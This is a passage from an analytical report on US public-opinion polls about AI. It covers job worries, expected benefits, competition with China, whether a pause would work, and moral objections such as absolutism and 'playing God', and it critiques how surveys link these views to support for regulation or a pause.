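Other polls cast some doubt on this. In a poll for *The Economist* on 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). The parties may differ more in how strongly they worry than in whether they worry. The evidence on age is also mixed. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that Generation Z was the most pessimistic about jobs, but in May, CBS News (2026) found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect fewer jobs.

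### Job worry and regulation among voters

Verasight surveyed 2,840 people in spring 2026 and used commercial voter files to check whether they had voted in 2024. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that 57% wanted the government to regulate AI significantly, 34% wanted some regulation and 9% preferred minimal regulation. Only pharmaceutical companies attracted more support for significant regulation. In the same survey, 78% agreed that AI would increase unemployment.

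Support for regulation varied much more between groups than the expectation of unemployment did:

| Group | Want significant regulation | Expect more unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Primary voters | 71% | 79% |
| General election voters | 59% | 78% |
| Non-voters | 50% | 78% |
| Democrats | 65% | 81% |
| Republicans | 54% | 74% |

Support for significant regulation was nine points higher among general election voters than among non-voters, although the two groups were equally likely to expect unemployment. Worry about jobs can't explain that gap unless voters hold that expectation more strongly or care more about unemployment.

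But worry about jobs could be a good predictor of support for regulation within each group. Suppose that 64% of the voters who expect unemployment want significant regulation, compared with 41% of other voters, and that the figures for non-voters are 55% and 32%. These figures would match the published totals. In both groups, support would then be 23 points higher among people who expect unemployment, but that expectation would contribute nothing to the difference between the groups. It would explain less than two points of the 11-point gap between Democrats and Republicans (7% of 23 points is 1.6).

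Party comparisons in other surveys are also a poor guide to what drives policy views. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were confident in AI to act in the public interest, yet similar shares (62% and 57%) wanted strict regulation. By contrast, in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues found that local elected officials in 2022 and 2023 had similar expectations across parties about most risks and benefits, but Democrats were more supportive of regulation.

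In the ABC News poll, 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. The parties were even further apart on inequality, which 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans called a high risk. For extinction, the figures were 40% and 24%. These gaps don't establish that concern about inequality drives demand for regulation more than concern about extinction does, because Democrats may both worry more about inequality and be more critical of a Republican administration, with neither view causing the other.

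People who worry about jobs may also want remedies other than restrictions on AI. In the survey by Hatz and colleagues, 76% of officials thought retraining would be beneficial, but only 24% thought a universal basic income would be. Either policy could accompany rapid AI development, so a weak link between job worry and support for a pause would not show that people were unconcerned about unemployment.

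### Voters and AI experts on eighteen risks

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey with the most detailed risk questions. In October 2023, the researchers asked 400 registered US voters and 120 people who had published papers at leading machine learning conferences about 18 possible harms, including monopolies, job losses, loss of privacy, terrorist weapons, energy use, war between the United States and China, and human extinction.

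For each harm, respondents gave a percentage chance that it would happen "in the next decade or two" and rated its impact on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. Testing Sjöberg's claim about severity requires measuring likelihood and impact separately in this way. Respondents then chose whether to accelerate AI progress, maintain its rate, slow it down or pause it indefinitely.

Voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than experts did. Both groups considered existential risks less likely than economic or ethical ones but much more damaging. The gap between voters and experts was widest on the impact of misuse, such as terrorist attacks with AI weapons. Voters were also more likely than experts to want AI progress slowed rather than maintained or accelerated.

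Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that the difference over pace is broadly in line with the difference in perceived risk. But with only two groups, almost anything that distinguishes AI researchers from other people could explain the difference over pace, including income and familiarity with the technology. The experts also may not be typical of their field, since only 120 of the 8,000 researchers contacted took part.

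The researchers also argue that policy would best calm public concern by balancing efforts across all classes of risk. This is plausible, since their ratings show that people worry about many things. But people could rate ten harms as serious and still base their views on pace mainly on one of them. Testing this would require using the risk ratings to predict each person's preferred pace, and the researchers' published model of that preference estimates only the share who chose each option.

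### Testing the harms against each other

The claim that a particular concern predicts policy support, once others are held constant, calls for a regression with the concerns entered together:

support for a pause = *a* + *b*₁ × extinction estimate + *b*₂ × job worry + *b*₃ × misuse worry + controls.

Here *b*₁ is based on a comparison of people with different extinction estimates but the same level of worry about jobs and misuse. Age, party and trust in government would be sensible controls.

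The results could look very different from the separate correlations. Suppose that each of the three concerns correlates with each of the others at 0.5, and that their correlations with support are as in the second column below. The joint model, with every measure standardised and no other controls, would then give the coefficients in the third (the numbers are invented):

| Concern | Correlation with support | Coefficient in the joint model |
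|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Jobs | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Misuse | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The correlations differ only modestly, but the coefficient for misuse is three times the one for extinction. In this example, most of the correlation between expecting extinction and support arises because people who expect extinction also tend to worry about the other two harms. Polls that report each concern separately can't distinguish this case from one in which extinction matters most.

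A joint model can also understate the effect of worry about misuse. Some people may expect extinction because they think terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon, so holding their extinction estimate constant removes part of that worry's effect. If the extinction answers are noisy, some of their effect would show up in the coefficients for worries about jobs and misuse instead. When nearly everyone expects job losses, researchers need to record how strongly people hold that view, because a yes-or-no question would leave little variation to analyse.

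None of the surveys described so far reports results from this model. Elsey and Moss's regression came closest, but its controls for general worry and expected harm didn't separate jobs from misuse, so it can't show which ordinary harms mattered or how much. CBS News asked the same people about misuse, autonomous harm, jobs and restriction, but reported only simple comparisons.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues measured all three predictors and a preference about pace, and their data are public, so anyone could fit the model to their 396 usable voter responses. If the correlations resembled the invented ones above, each coefficient would have a margin of error of roughly 0.1, or nearly 0.2 with the survey's weights. The analysis could probably detect a coefficient of 0.30 but would often miss one of 0.10. Testing whether making people more afraid of job losses changes their policy views would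 require an experiment.

### Loss of human control

One objection to all these comparisons is that they draw the line between catastrophe and ordinary harm in the wrong place. Many people who want restrictions may fear losing control of AI, which can mean either a malfunction or a permanent loss of human power. If analysts count every such fear as an ordinary harm, they will understate how much catastrophe matters. The widespread wish for human control in the AP-NORC poll could reflect either fear. One respondent, a truck driver, told the Los Angeles Times that his main concern was jobs, including his own, but he also mentioned the killer robots in the film *Terminator*.

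The survey of voters and experts gives the reply some support. One of its scenarios was an AI that takes over the world's governments and imposes a form of rule most people would reject. Such a takeover, if permanent, would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. Ratings of how damaging it would be correlated with the same ratings for extinction, at 0.66 among voters and 0.73 among experts. In both groups, likelihood estimates for the catastrophic risks also clustered together.

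Other questions about control concern milder harms. The 62% who saw a high risk of people becoming unable to make decisions without AI were probably thinking of dependence, since only 33% saw a high risk of extinction. The Civiqs respondents who complained of too little control seem to have meant weak oversight. CBS News asked about models acting on their own to harm people, which could mean human extinction or an AI agent breaking into a company's computers.

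How analysts classify such an item can change their conclusion. Suppose that support for a pause correlates at 0.45 with fear of losing control and at 0.35 with the extinction estimate, and that these two predictors correlate at 0.66 with each other. In a model with both predictors, the coefficient for loss of control is 0.39 and the one for extinction falls to 0.09. Analysts would then conclude that concern about catastrophe hardly affects support if they classified loss of control as an ordinary harm, but the opposite if they classified it as a catastrophe. A survey could avoid the problem by asking for the chance that AI will permanently take power from humans, and asking separately about dependence on AI and about accidents that people could recover from.

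## Survey evidence on expected benefits and the costs of slowing down

People may also want to slow AI because they think they would lose little. Someone who expects no great benefits from AI, and doesn't mind whether the United States stays ahead of China, could support a pause even if they think catastrophe is very unlikely. In the notation used earlier, their *C* is close to zero.

If people weigh gains against losses, the benefits they expect from AI should matter more to their views on slowing it than to their views on regulating it. In the illustration, a catastrophe is a loss of 1,000 and a pause is a loss of 6. If the pause lowered the risk by one percentage point, a gain of 10, someone with typical expectations should support it. An enthusiast who expects three times the usual benefits would lose 18 and should oppose it. But she should support a safety rule that lowered the risk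 by as much with a tenth of the delay, because she would lose only 1.8. Optimists about AI could therefore reasonably favour regulation while opposing a pause.

### Benefits and values before ChatGPT

The most detailed study of expected benefits, *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022), surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 master's students who had just taken an AI course at Georgia Tech. It dates from April and May 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The researchers call the students experts, though most worked in computing more generally and only about 12% worked directly in AI. Respondents rated on five-point scales whether AI would benefit them personally, whether it would benefit society, whether it should be used, whether it should be "carefully managed" and whether the government should regulate it.

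The survey also measured four outlooks, which the researchers call cultural values. Two were individualism, the view that people should look after themselves without interference from society, and egalitarianism, the desire for more equality between groups. The other two were a general aversion to risk and scepticism about technology.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues analysed the public's answers with a structural equation model, which is a set of regressions fitted together. They assumed that demographics and cultural values could influence expected benefits, and that all three could influence support for using, managing and regulating AI. Individualism, for example, could affect support for regulation directly or by changing the benefits people expected. Like the latent-variable models described earlier, the model estimates each cultural value from the answers to several statements, in this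 case four. Software then finds the strengths of these influences that best reproduce the correlations in the data.

To see how much each group of arrows mattered, the researchers removed it and fitted the model again. These are the shares of variation in support that each version explained:

| Version of the model | Using AI | Careful management | Government regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All arrows | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
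| No arrows from cultural values | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| No arrows from expected benefits | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Removing cultural values from the model reduced the variation it explained in support for regulation by more than half, while removing expected benefits reduced it only slightly. The researchers conclude that expected benefits strongly predict support for using AI but have much less influence on support for governing it.

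The 0.77 looks odd, because removing a predictor shouldn't increase the explained variation. With no paths from benefits to support, the model probably distorted its estimates of people's values to account for the close match between benefits and support. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues themselves advise caution about the explained variation in support for use. The same distortion could hide a modest role for benefits in the regulation column.

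The comparison with the students supports the same conclusion as the model. The students scored 1.04 points higher than the public on personal benefit, 0.82 higher on benefit to society and 1.17 higher on support for using AI, but the two groups differed by only 0.02 points on government regulation. However, the students were less individualistic, which could have raised their support for regulation and cancelled out the effect of their optimism.

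Some differences within the public fit less well with the idea that people want regulation because they expect little from AI. Older and more conservative respondents expected less benefit than others but also supported government regulation less. City dwellers and people with higher incomes expected more benefit for themselves and supported regulation more.

The model assumes that expected benefits influence policy views and not the reverse, but the researchers acknowledge that models with different causal paths could fit the data equally well. The model also doesn't include the risks people see in AI. One statement used to measure scepticism about technology was that technology "has become dangerous and unmanageable", so part of the effect attributed to values may be fear of harm.

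### Expected impact and regulation in 2026

Newer data show a clearer link. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) is the source of the finding that 65% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. It also gives the figure for three groups with different expectations about AI's impact on the country over ten years:

| Expected impact of AI | Share of sample | Say government has done too little |
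|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 22% | 83% |
| Equally positive and negative | 32% | 57% |
| Very positive | 7% | 43% |

The 40-point gap between the extremes shows that demand for regulation follows expectations to some extent. But only about 90 respondents expected a very positive impact, so the 43% figure has a margin of error of roughly 13 points. If demand for regulation falls steadily from the most pessimistic group to the most optimistic, the published shares imply that expected impact accounts for about 5–12% of the variation in answers. Bullock and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between perceived risk and support for slowing AI, which implies that 36% of the variation is shared, but they used indexes, which are less noisy than single questions.

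The Annenberg question was also about AI's overall impact, not its benefits. Someone who answers "very negative" may expect great benefits but even greater harms, or may simply dislike AI, as the affect heuristic suggests.

The center repeated the survey in June and July, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) breaks down the results by how often people use AI. Among people who had not used it in the past month, 54% expected a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Yet 71% of non-users and 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little. As with the Georgia Tech students, the groups differed much more in optimism than in demand for regulation.

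Because 1,241 people answered both surveys, the center could also measure how individuals changed. Opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61% in four months, while the share expecting a negative impact from AI hardly changed (42%, then 39%). Many people came to oppose data centres, which the AI industry needs, without becoming more pessimistic about AI itself. However, data centres raise local issues such as electricity bills, so opposition to them is weak evidence of views on slowing AI.

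### Expected benefits and slowing

None of these questions asked about slowing AI, where expected benefits should matter more. The closest to a direct test is Elsey and Moss's 2023 finding that people who expected more harm than good from AI were more likely to support a pause. It doesn't show whether low expected benefits or high expected harms explain that support. Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted AI were less supportive of slowing it, but none of their indexes measured expected benefits.

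Other polls make it unlikely that low expectations explain most of the support for caution. In a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with US technological competitiveness, 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that six in ten expected AI to improve US scientific research, based on polling by the same two organisations. If both figures describe the same public, at least two thirds of the people who expected better science, or 40% of all adults, also accepted slower AI development.

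The evidence on pace is less informative. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% of adults in the May poll for *The Economist* said AI was moving too fast. Since 51% were pessimistic about AI's effects on society, at least 20% thought it was moving too fast without being pessimistic. But these people could all have been undecided, so the totals don't show that any of the 25% who were optimistic wanted AI to slow down.

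Most Americans in a September 2026 CBS News poll thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, which CBS News gives as one reason so few wanted to stop AI completely. This explanation is plausible, since a permanent halt would give up the breakthroughs while a slowdown would only delay them. Testing it would require comparing whether people who expected breakthroughs were less likely to want a slowdown, which CBS News does not report. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because people who agree that AI will produce a cancer treatment can disagree about how bad a five-year delay would be.

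### Falling behind China

The drawback of slowing down that pollsters mention most often is losing ground to China. When Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 to choose between a careful approach and staying ahead of countries like China, eight in ten chose the careful approach and two in ten chose staying ahead. Voters didn't necessarily have government rules in mind, since their most common answer when asked who should oversee AI was the technology industry (28%).

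Older surveys found similar results. In September 2023, the AI Policy Institute commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,118 Americans that included five questions about whether it was better for the United States to build advanced AI than to let China do so first. Vox reports that most respondents rejected this argument on all five questions. For example, 67% wanted to restrict how powerful AI models could become even if American companies risked falling behind China, and 14% disagreed.

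Many Americans still care about the AI race. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found in June that 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22% considered it not too important or not at all important. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, slightly under half rated competing with China as highly important for the government, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times. CBS News found that most people wanted AI to slow down but also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Both can happen only if China slows down too or is already well behind. In Pew's survey, only 12% said the United States was more advanced in AI, while 36% said China was.

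Concern about China seems to reduce support for slowing AI in some groups. Men, Republicans and people aged 65 and over were the keenest on US leadership in Pew's survey, and they were also more likely than women, Democrats and people under 30 to choose speed in the Fox News poll. The age pattern is especially suggestive because it reversed in an Axios Harris poll question that did not mention China. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that when this poll asked whether companies should get AI right even if progress was slower, 91% of baby boomers chose the slower option, the most of any generation, compared with 74% of Generation Z. Older people may be more cautious than the young until a question reminds them of China, but other differences between the two polls could also explain the reversal.

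In an undated survey, America's New Majority Project, a polling project with a partisan sponsor, asked the same people twice about the speed of AI development. At first, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After respondents had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50% preferred limits and 33% preferred allowing rapid development. This shift is better evidence that concern about China affects policy preferences than any comparison between polls. It probably overstates the effect, because the survey had no comparison group and respondents heard about China just before they answered again.

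### Alternatives and sponsors

A forced choice measures how people rank two options, so support for a policy can depend heavily on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute demonstrated this in June 2026 with 1,007 likely voters from online opt-in panels, and its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives the results of three forced choices. The "ban" in these choices would have stopped systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, so it is a pause as this report uses the term.

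| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| A pause or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Mandatory standards or a pause | 66% | 21% | 13% |

Support for the pause was 63% in one choice and 21% in another. These results are consistent if most voters rank standards first, a pause second and no regulation last. But a journalist could accurately report either that most voters prefer a pause or that only a fifth do.

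The standards option included guardrails to prevent AI from evading human control or being used to make bioweapons. A respondent who assumed that these would work had little to gain from a pause. The alternative offered could also affect how strongly support for a pause is linked to catastrophe estimates. Even people with moderate estimates may prefer a pause to no regulation, while mainly those who think standards would fail may prefer it to mandatory standards. Two surveys of the same population could therefore find links of different strengths if they offered different alternatives.

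Forced choices can also make one option unattractive. Respondents to the Axios Harris poll chose between getting AI right and making rapid progress despite potential errors, and 23% chose rapid progress. Some of the other 77% may have been rejecting the errors more than the speed.

Poll sponsors choose both the options and the arguments attached to them. TIME reports that the AI Policy Institute, which favours a more cautious path for AI, polled voters in 2024 and described a "careful controlled approach" as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Someone worried about China therefore had a reason to choose caution, and 75% of both Democrats and Republicans chose it. America's New Majority Project, by contrast, presents its results as evidence that the threat from China can soften support for restrictions, and it asked its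 second question after raising that topic.

Yet the majority for caution doesn't seem to depend on who pays for the poll. Before raising China, America's New Majority Project found 66% in favour of limits, almost the same as the AI Policy Institute's 67%. Gallup's survey with a partner that has a professional interest in American competitiveness found an even larger majority for safety rules. It is unclear how much of this support would remain after a sustained argument about China, since one round of questions reduced it by 16 points.

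### Whether people think a pause would work

As noted earlier, a high catastrophe estimate is a reason to support a pause only for people who think a pause would lower it. This can hide the link between estimates and support. With the same losses of 1,000 and 6, suppose that people disagree about both the risk and how much of it a pause would remove:

| Estimated risk without a pause | Pause would remove half the risk | Pause would remove a hundredth of the risk |
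|---|---|---|
| 2% | Gain of 10, so support | Gain of 0.2, so oppose |
| 40% | Gain of 200, so support | Gain of 4, so oppose |

If half the people in each row think a pause would be effective, support is 50% in both rows. A pollster who asked only about people's risk estimates and their support for a pause would find no link between the two, although everyone in the example took their estimate into account. If people with high estimates were also more likely to doubt that a pause would work, the link could be negative.

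Several surveys have measured parts of this belief. In the America's New Majority Project poll, 74% did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. At least 40% of the sample must have both distrusted China and initially preferred limits on rapid US development, and at least 24% must have distrusted China and still preferred limits after considering the Chinese threat. These respondents may have thought that American limits would reduce the danger from American systems whatever China did, or they may have wanted limits for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, such as jobs.

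Some people see hope for international control of AI. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 US adults in spring 2025. On ten-point scales, 72% rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and 78% rated monitoring the most capable systems that high, so at least half gave both that rating. The researchers also asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. "None of the above" was the most common single answer, but more than half of those who made another choice picked either a multinational or a public-private partnership. People who thought monitoring was more important were more likely to choose a multinational partnership. Concern about Chinese leadership was not clearly associated with that choice.

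Doubts about the US government's competence don't seem to reduce demand for regulation either, at least when the parties are compared. Democrats were more sceptical of the government's competence than Republicans in the February 2026 Pew Research Center survey mentioned earlier. Yet in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that began the same week, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. Democrats' answers in both surveys may partly express disapproval of a Republican administration. Belief in the government's effectiveness may matter more when individuals are compared, as Bullock and colleagues' results for their government index suggested.

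People can believe that a government could enforce a rule without believing that the rule would prevent a catastrophe. For example, someone might think Congress could halt every large AI project in the country for a year, but that the danger would be just as great when work resumed. None of the polls described so far asked people to estimate the chance of catastrophe both with and without a pause.

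## Studies of moral objections: naturalness, consent and "playing God"

For some people, the chance of catastrophe with and without a pause may be beside the point. They may believe that humans have no business creating minds, that AI is unnatural, or that companies have no right to build something so consequential without asking the public. Such an objection adds a term to the earlier arithmetic. Let *M* stand for how wrong a person thinks it is to build the technology, whatever happens afterwards. They should support a restriction when

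(*p* − *q*) × *L* + *M* > *C*.

If a catastrophe is a loss of 1,000 and a pause is a loss of 6, someone whose *M* is 4 should support a pause that cuts the risk by more than 0.2 percentage points, instead of the usual 0.6. Someone whose *M* is 7 should support a pause even if they think AI is perfectly safe. Absolutists, who say their opposition would hold however small the risks and however large the benefits, are in effect setting *M* above any possible *C*.

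Absolutists would weaken the link between catastrophe estimates and policy views without removing it. Suppose 40 of every 100 people want a pause on moral grounds whatever their estimate, and support among the other 60 rises from 20% for those with low estimates to 60% for those with high ones. Support in the whole sample would then rise only from 52% to 76%.

### Absolutist opposition to genetically modified food

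The usual way of measuring absolutism comes from research on "protected values", which people refuse to trade for money or other benefits. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, applied it to a sample of US adults in summer 2013. Respondents counted as opponents if they disagreed with "I do not oppose this" about genetically engineering plants and animals, and as absolutists if they also agreed that it should be banned "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". Of all respondents, 64% were opponents, and 71% of those opponents were absolutists.

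Some people seem to have misread the questions. Another 56 respondents said they did not oppose genetic engineering but also said it should be prohibited whatever the benefits. They made up 16% of everyone who said they were not opposed, and the researchers excluded them.

Scott and colleagues also asked the same questions about fishing in a way that kills dolphins, and 72% of respondents gave absolutist answers. Such fishing harms dolphins by definition, so refusing to allow it "no matter how minor the risks" is little evidence of indifference to harm.

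Respondents then imagined people eating genetically modified tomatoes, apples, tuna and milk, and rated their own disgust from 1 to 9. Absolutists averaged 5.5, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6. Disgust distinguished absolutists from other opponents even after the researchers controlled for factors including perceived risks and benefits, trust, religiosity and politics.

But disgust was a much weaker predictor of policy views than perceived risk was. In a regression predicting each respondent's average support for five restrictions, such as a national ban on sales, the standardised coefficient was 0.12 for disgust and 0.55 for perceived risk. The regression also included perceived benefits and trust in institutions, neither of which had a clear association with support. So people who saw more risk wanted stricter rules, even though most opponents claimed that risks made no difference.

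### Whether stated absolutism survives probing

Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed the same data and found that perceived risk predicted support for restrictions at least as well among absolutists (coefficient 0.56) as among other people (0.41). Disgust was not significantly associated with support among absolutists. Gray and Schein concluded that absolutists misjudge their own reasoning and really object to perceived harm.

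They also calculated that harm accounted for over 30 times as much of the variation among absolutists as disgust did. This figure exaggerates the difference, because the model behind it counts only the variation that disgust explains separately from perceived risk and anger. In the full sample, disgust correlated at 0.36 with support for restrictions, so on its own it would account for 13% of the variation.

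The link with perceived risk doesn't refute absolutism either. A person with a protected value refuses to trade it away, but can also think that violating it does great harm. Gray and Schein's own example is child prostitution, which nearly everyone considers terribly harmful and would prohibit whatever its supposed benefits. Moral conviction could even strengthen the link if people who think a technology is wrong become more willing to believe it is dangerous.

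A better test is to remove the harm and see whether the objection remains. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* reports five studies of people who had agreed with the key statement, most of whom either misunderstood it or could not give a valid answer. Clarifying the question and screening out people who couldn't answer it reduced absolutism to nearly zero. When researchers helped opponents imagine a world where genetically modified food was safe and useful, most were willing to welcome it there.

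This is the strongest evidence against taking absolutist answers literally, although the screening may have removed some real absolutists. Someone who can't imagine safe genetically modified food may be confused by the question, or may oppose such food so firmly that they refuse to consider the possibility.

Real arguments seem to reduce absolutism less than imagined worlds do. In a pilot study, Scott and colleagues randomly assigned some online workers to read ten arguments for genetically modified food before answering the absolutism questions. In that group, 29% were absolutists, compared with 35% of those who answered the questions first. With 337 participants, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a slight rise to a fall of about 16 points.

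Both findings could be right. Opponents might accept genetically modified food if it were safe, but not believe anyone who says it is. Their policy views would then follow their risk beliefs, but evidence would do little to change those beliefs. A campaigner might call such people absolutists even if their *M* were zero.

In a 2019 conference talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin reported that opposition to genetically engineered food responded specifically to moral counter-arguments. If that result holds up, it favours a moral interpretation, since people who were mainly afraid should respond more to reassurance about safety.

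Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) have since repeated the survey in the United States, France and Germany in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*. In the United States, 81% of opponents said they would want a prohibition regardless of risks and benefits, and the shares in France and Germany were higher. These absolutists favoured restrictive policies more than other opponents did and were more willing to take part in activism. Their answers are therefore meaningful, but they may identify the strongest opponents rather than people who have stopped thinking about consequences.

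### Disgust, unease and "playing God"

Disgust at food can't explain much opposition to AI, and even opposition to genetically modified food may come from a different emotion. In *What lies beneath?*, Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017) asked 130 students how disgusting they found unpleasant things such as mouldy leftovers and a stranger's sweaty palms. The students also rated specific feelings, including nausea and being "creeped out". Three weeks after the last of these ratings, they said whether they favoured restrictions on genetically modified food, nuclear power and stem cell research, regardless of the benefits and risks.

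Students who were easily creeped out were more absolutist about the three technologies combined, but a tendency to feel nauseated had no independent link with absolutism. In a follow-up survey, students associated feeling creeped out with unease about a possible threat. An apparent moral objection may therefore begin as fear of a harm that people can't identify. Such fear would fit objections to AI better than disgust does, though the sample was small and came from one university.

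"Playing God" is a broader idea that can apply to machines as well as crops. In a series of studies, Waytz and Young (2019, *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science*) found that people condemned scientific procedures they thought involved playing God. People with a stronger general aversion to playing God were less willing to fund the US National Science Foundation and gave less to organisations that support new procedures.

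However, new practices seemed more like playing God than established ones, and reminding people of an existing case of playing God made them less concerned. An objection that weakens with familiarity isn't strictly absolutist. Newness also makes hazards seem riskier, so aversion to playing God and fear of the unknown may overlap.

Sjöberg's *Perceived risk and tampering with nature* (2000) connects moral views to risk more directly. He added questions about whether a technology interferes with nature to the standard ratings of dread and novelty, and they considerably improved predictions of how risky people thought it was. If AI is similar, someone who thinks creating artificial minds is unnatural may give a higher catastrophe estimate for that reason. A regression that holds the estimate constant would then hide part of the moral view's influence.

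Religious belief doesn't seem to explain opposition to genetically modified food. In Scott and colleagues' data, neither religiosity nor political orientation was clearly associated with support for restrictions, but people who felt more connected to nature were more supportive of them.

### Moral opposition to uses of AI

In the working paper *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues applied the same method to AI. They asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, and between 6% and 44% opposed each use outright. Most opponents said their view did not depend on the consequences. If "most" means more than half, these absolutists made up between 22% and 44% of the public for the least popular use and at most 6% for the most popular.

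An earlier abstract of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that most opponents of AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI disregarded risks and benefits, but that this was not true of the fourth use studied. That use seems to have been chatbots, since a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists them with the other three. Of the four uses, chatbots are the closest to the general-purpose systems that a pause would affect.

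Answers about the different uses were so closely related that a single underlying factor described them best. The researchers interpret this factor as a general moral sentiment about AI, but a general dislike or fear of AI would also produce a single factor, as the affect heuristic suggests. Opponents also tended to give practical reasons for their views, such as AI's effects on people. The researchers think these reasons conceal a moral reaction, but they may be the real reasons for the opposition.

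The most impressive result came when the researchers invited participants back 75 or 573 days later for a task in which using AI was to their advantage. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moral opposition used AI 42% less. Their answers evidently reflected something stable that they would give up an advantage for. But people who distrust AI's output would also avoid it, so the result doesn't show that the motive was moral.

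None of this is direct evidence of people's views on slowing or banning AI development, since someone might think it wrong to sell AI-generated art and have no view on whether laboratories should train larger models. The criticism of the genetically modified food studies also applies, because the AI studies seem to use the same kind of question. Nobody seems to have repeated the clarifying and screening steps for AI.

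### AI with subjective experience

The objection that humans shouldn't create minds is easiest to study in questions about AI that could feel or perceive. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). Each respondent saw seven randomly chosen statements from a set of fourteen about policy, risks and benefits.

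| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Public: agree | Public: disagree | AI researchers: agree | AI researchers: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers should never choose to build it | 41% | 31% | 17% | 59% |
| Governments should ban it | 31% | 41% | – | 66% |
| Governments should regulate it now | 66% | – | 41% | 40% |
| It is more dangerous to humanity than AI without such experience | 59% | 14% | 46% | 25% |

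The first two rows suggest that moral disapproval doesn't always lead to support for a law. More members of the public agreed than disagreed that developers should never build such systems, but more opposed than supported a government ban. Some people may think that building AI with feelings is wrong but that the government shouldn't forbid it, the same view that many people take of adultery.

People who agreed that developers should "never" build these systems may have been applying a moral rule, but they may also have been predicting harm. Most of the public thought such systems would be more dangerous to humanity (last row), so some people may have wanted to rule them out for safety. Others may have worried that the systems themselves would suffer, though this motive is probably less common, since respondents supported protecting the welfare of such systems much less than protecting animals.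 Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate concern for people, concern for AI systems and broader moral attitudes.

Religiosity might help identify moral objections if religious people supported a ban more than others who saw the same danger. Dreksler and colleagues included religiosity in exploratory regressions alongside age, gender, politics and use of AI, but don't discuss the results in the main paper. Even a clear association would be ambiguous unless the model also included perceived danger, because religious people may expect more harm from such systems.

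### Consent

Objections about consent concern who decides whether to build superintelligence. Someone could welcome the technology in principle and still think that no company may build it without the public's agreement. This view has two versions, which depend on risk to different degrees.

One version of the consent objection is that it is wrong to expose people to a danger they haven't accepted. This version assumes some risk, but the size of the risk may hardly matter. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could object as strongly as one who puts it at 30%, since neither has agreed to it. The other version is that a technology that will transform everyone's life needs public approval even if it is safe, so a person could hold it while putting the chance of catastrophe at zero.

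The Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Proof of safety alone would therefore not be enough to lift the prohibition. But it is impossible to tell from a signature which condition the signatory cares about. People who fear extinction have good reason to want a public veto as an extra safeguard, even if they don't value consent in itself.

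Polls have mostly asked about the safety condition. For example, the 64% who backed a pause in the institute's survey that autumn might have been content to let companies proceed without consulting anyone once developers had proved the technology safe. Sargent and colleagues came closer to the question of consent when they asked whom people would trust to manage increasingly capable AI. But a person who answers "none of the above" may not think a public vote is necessary.

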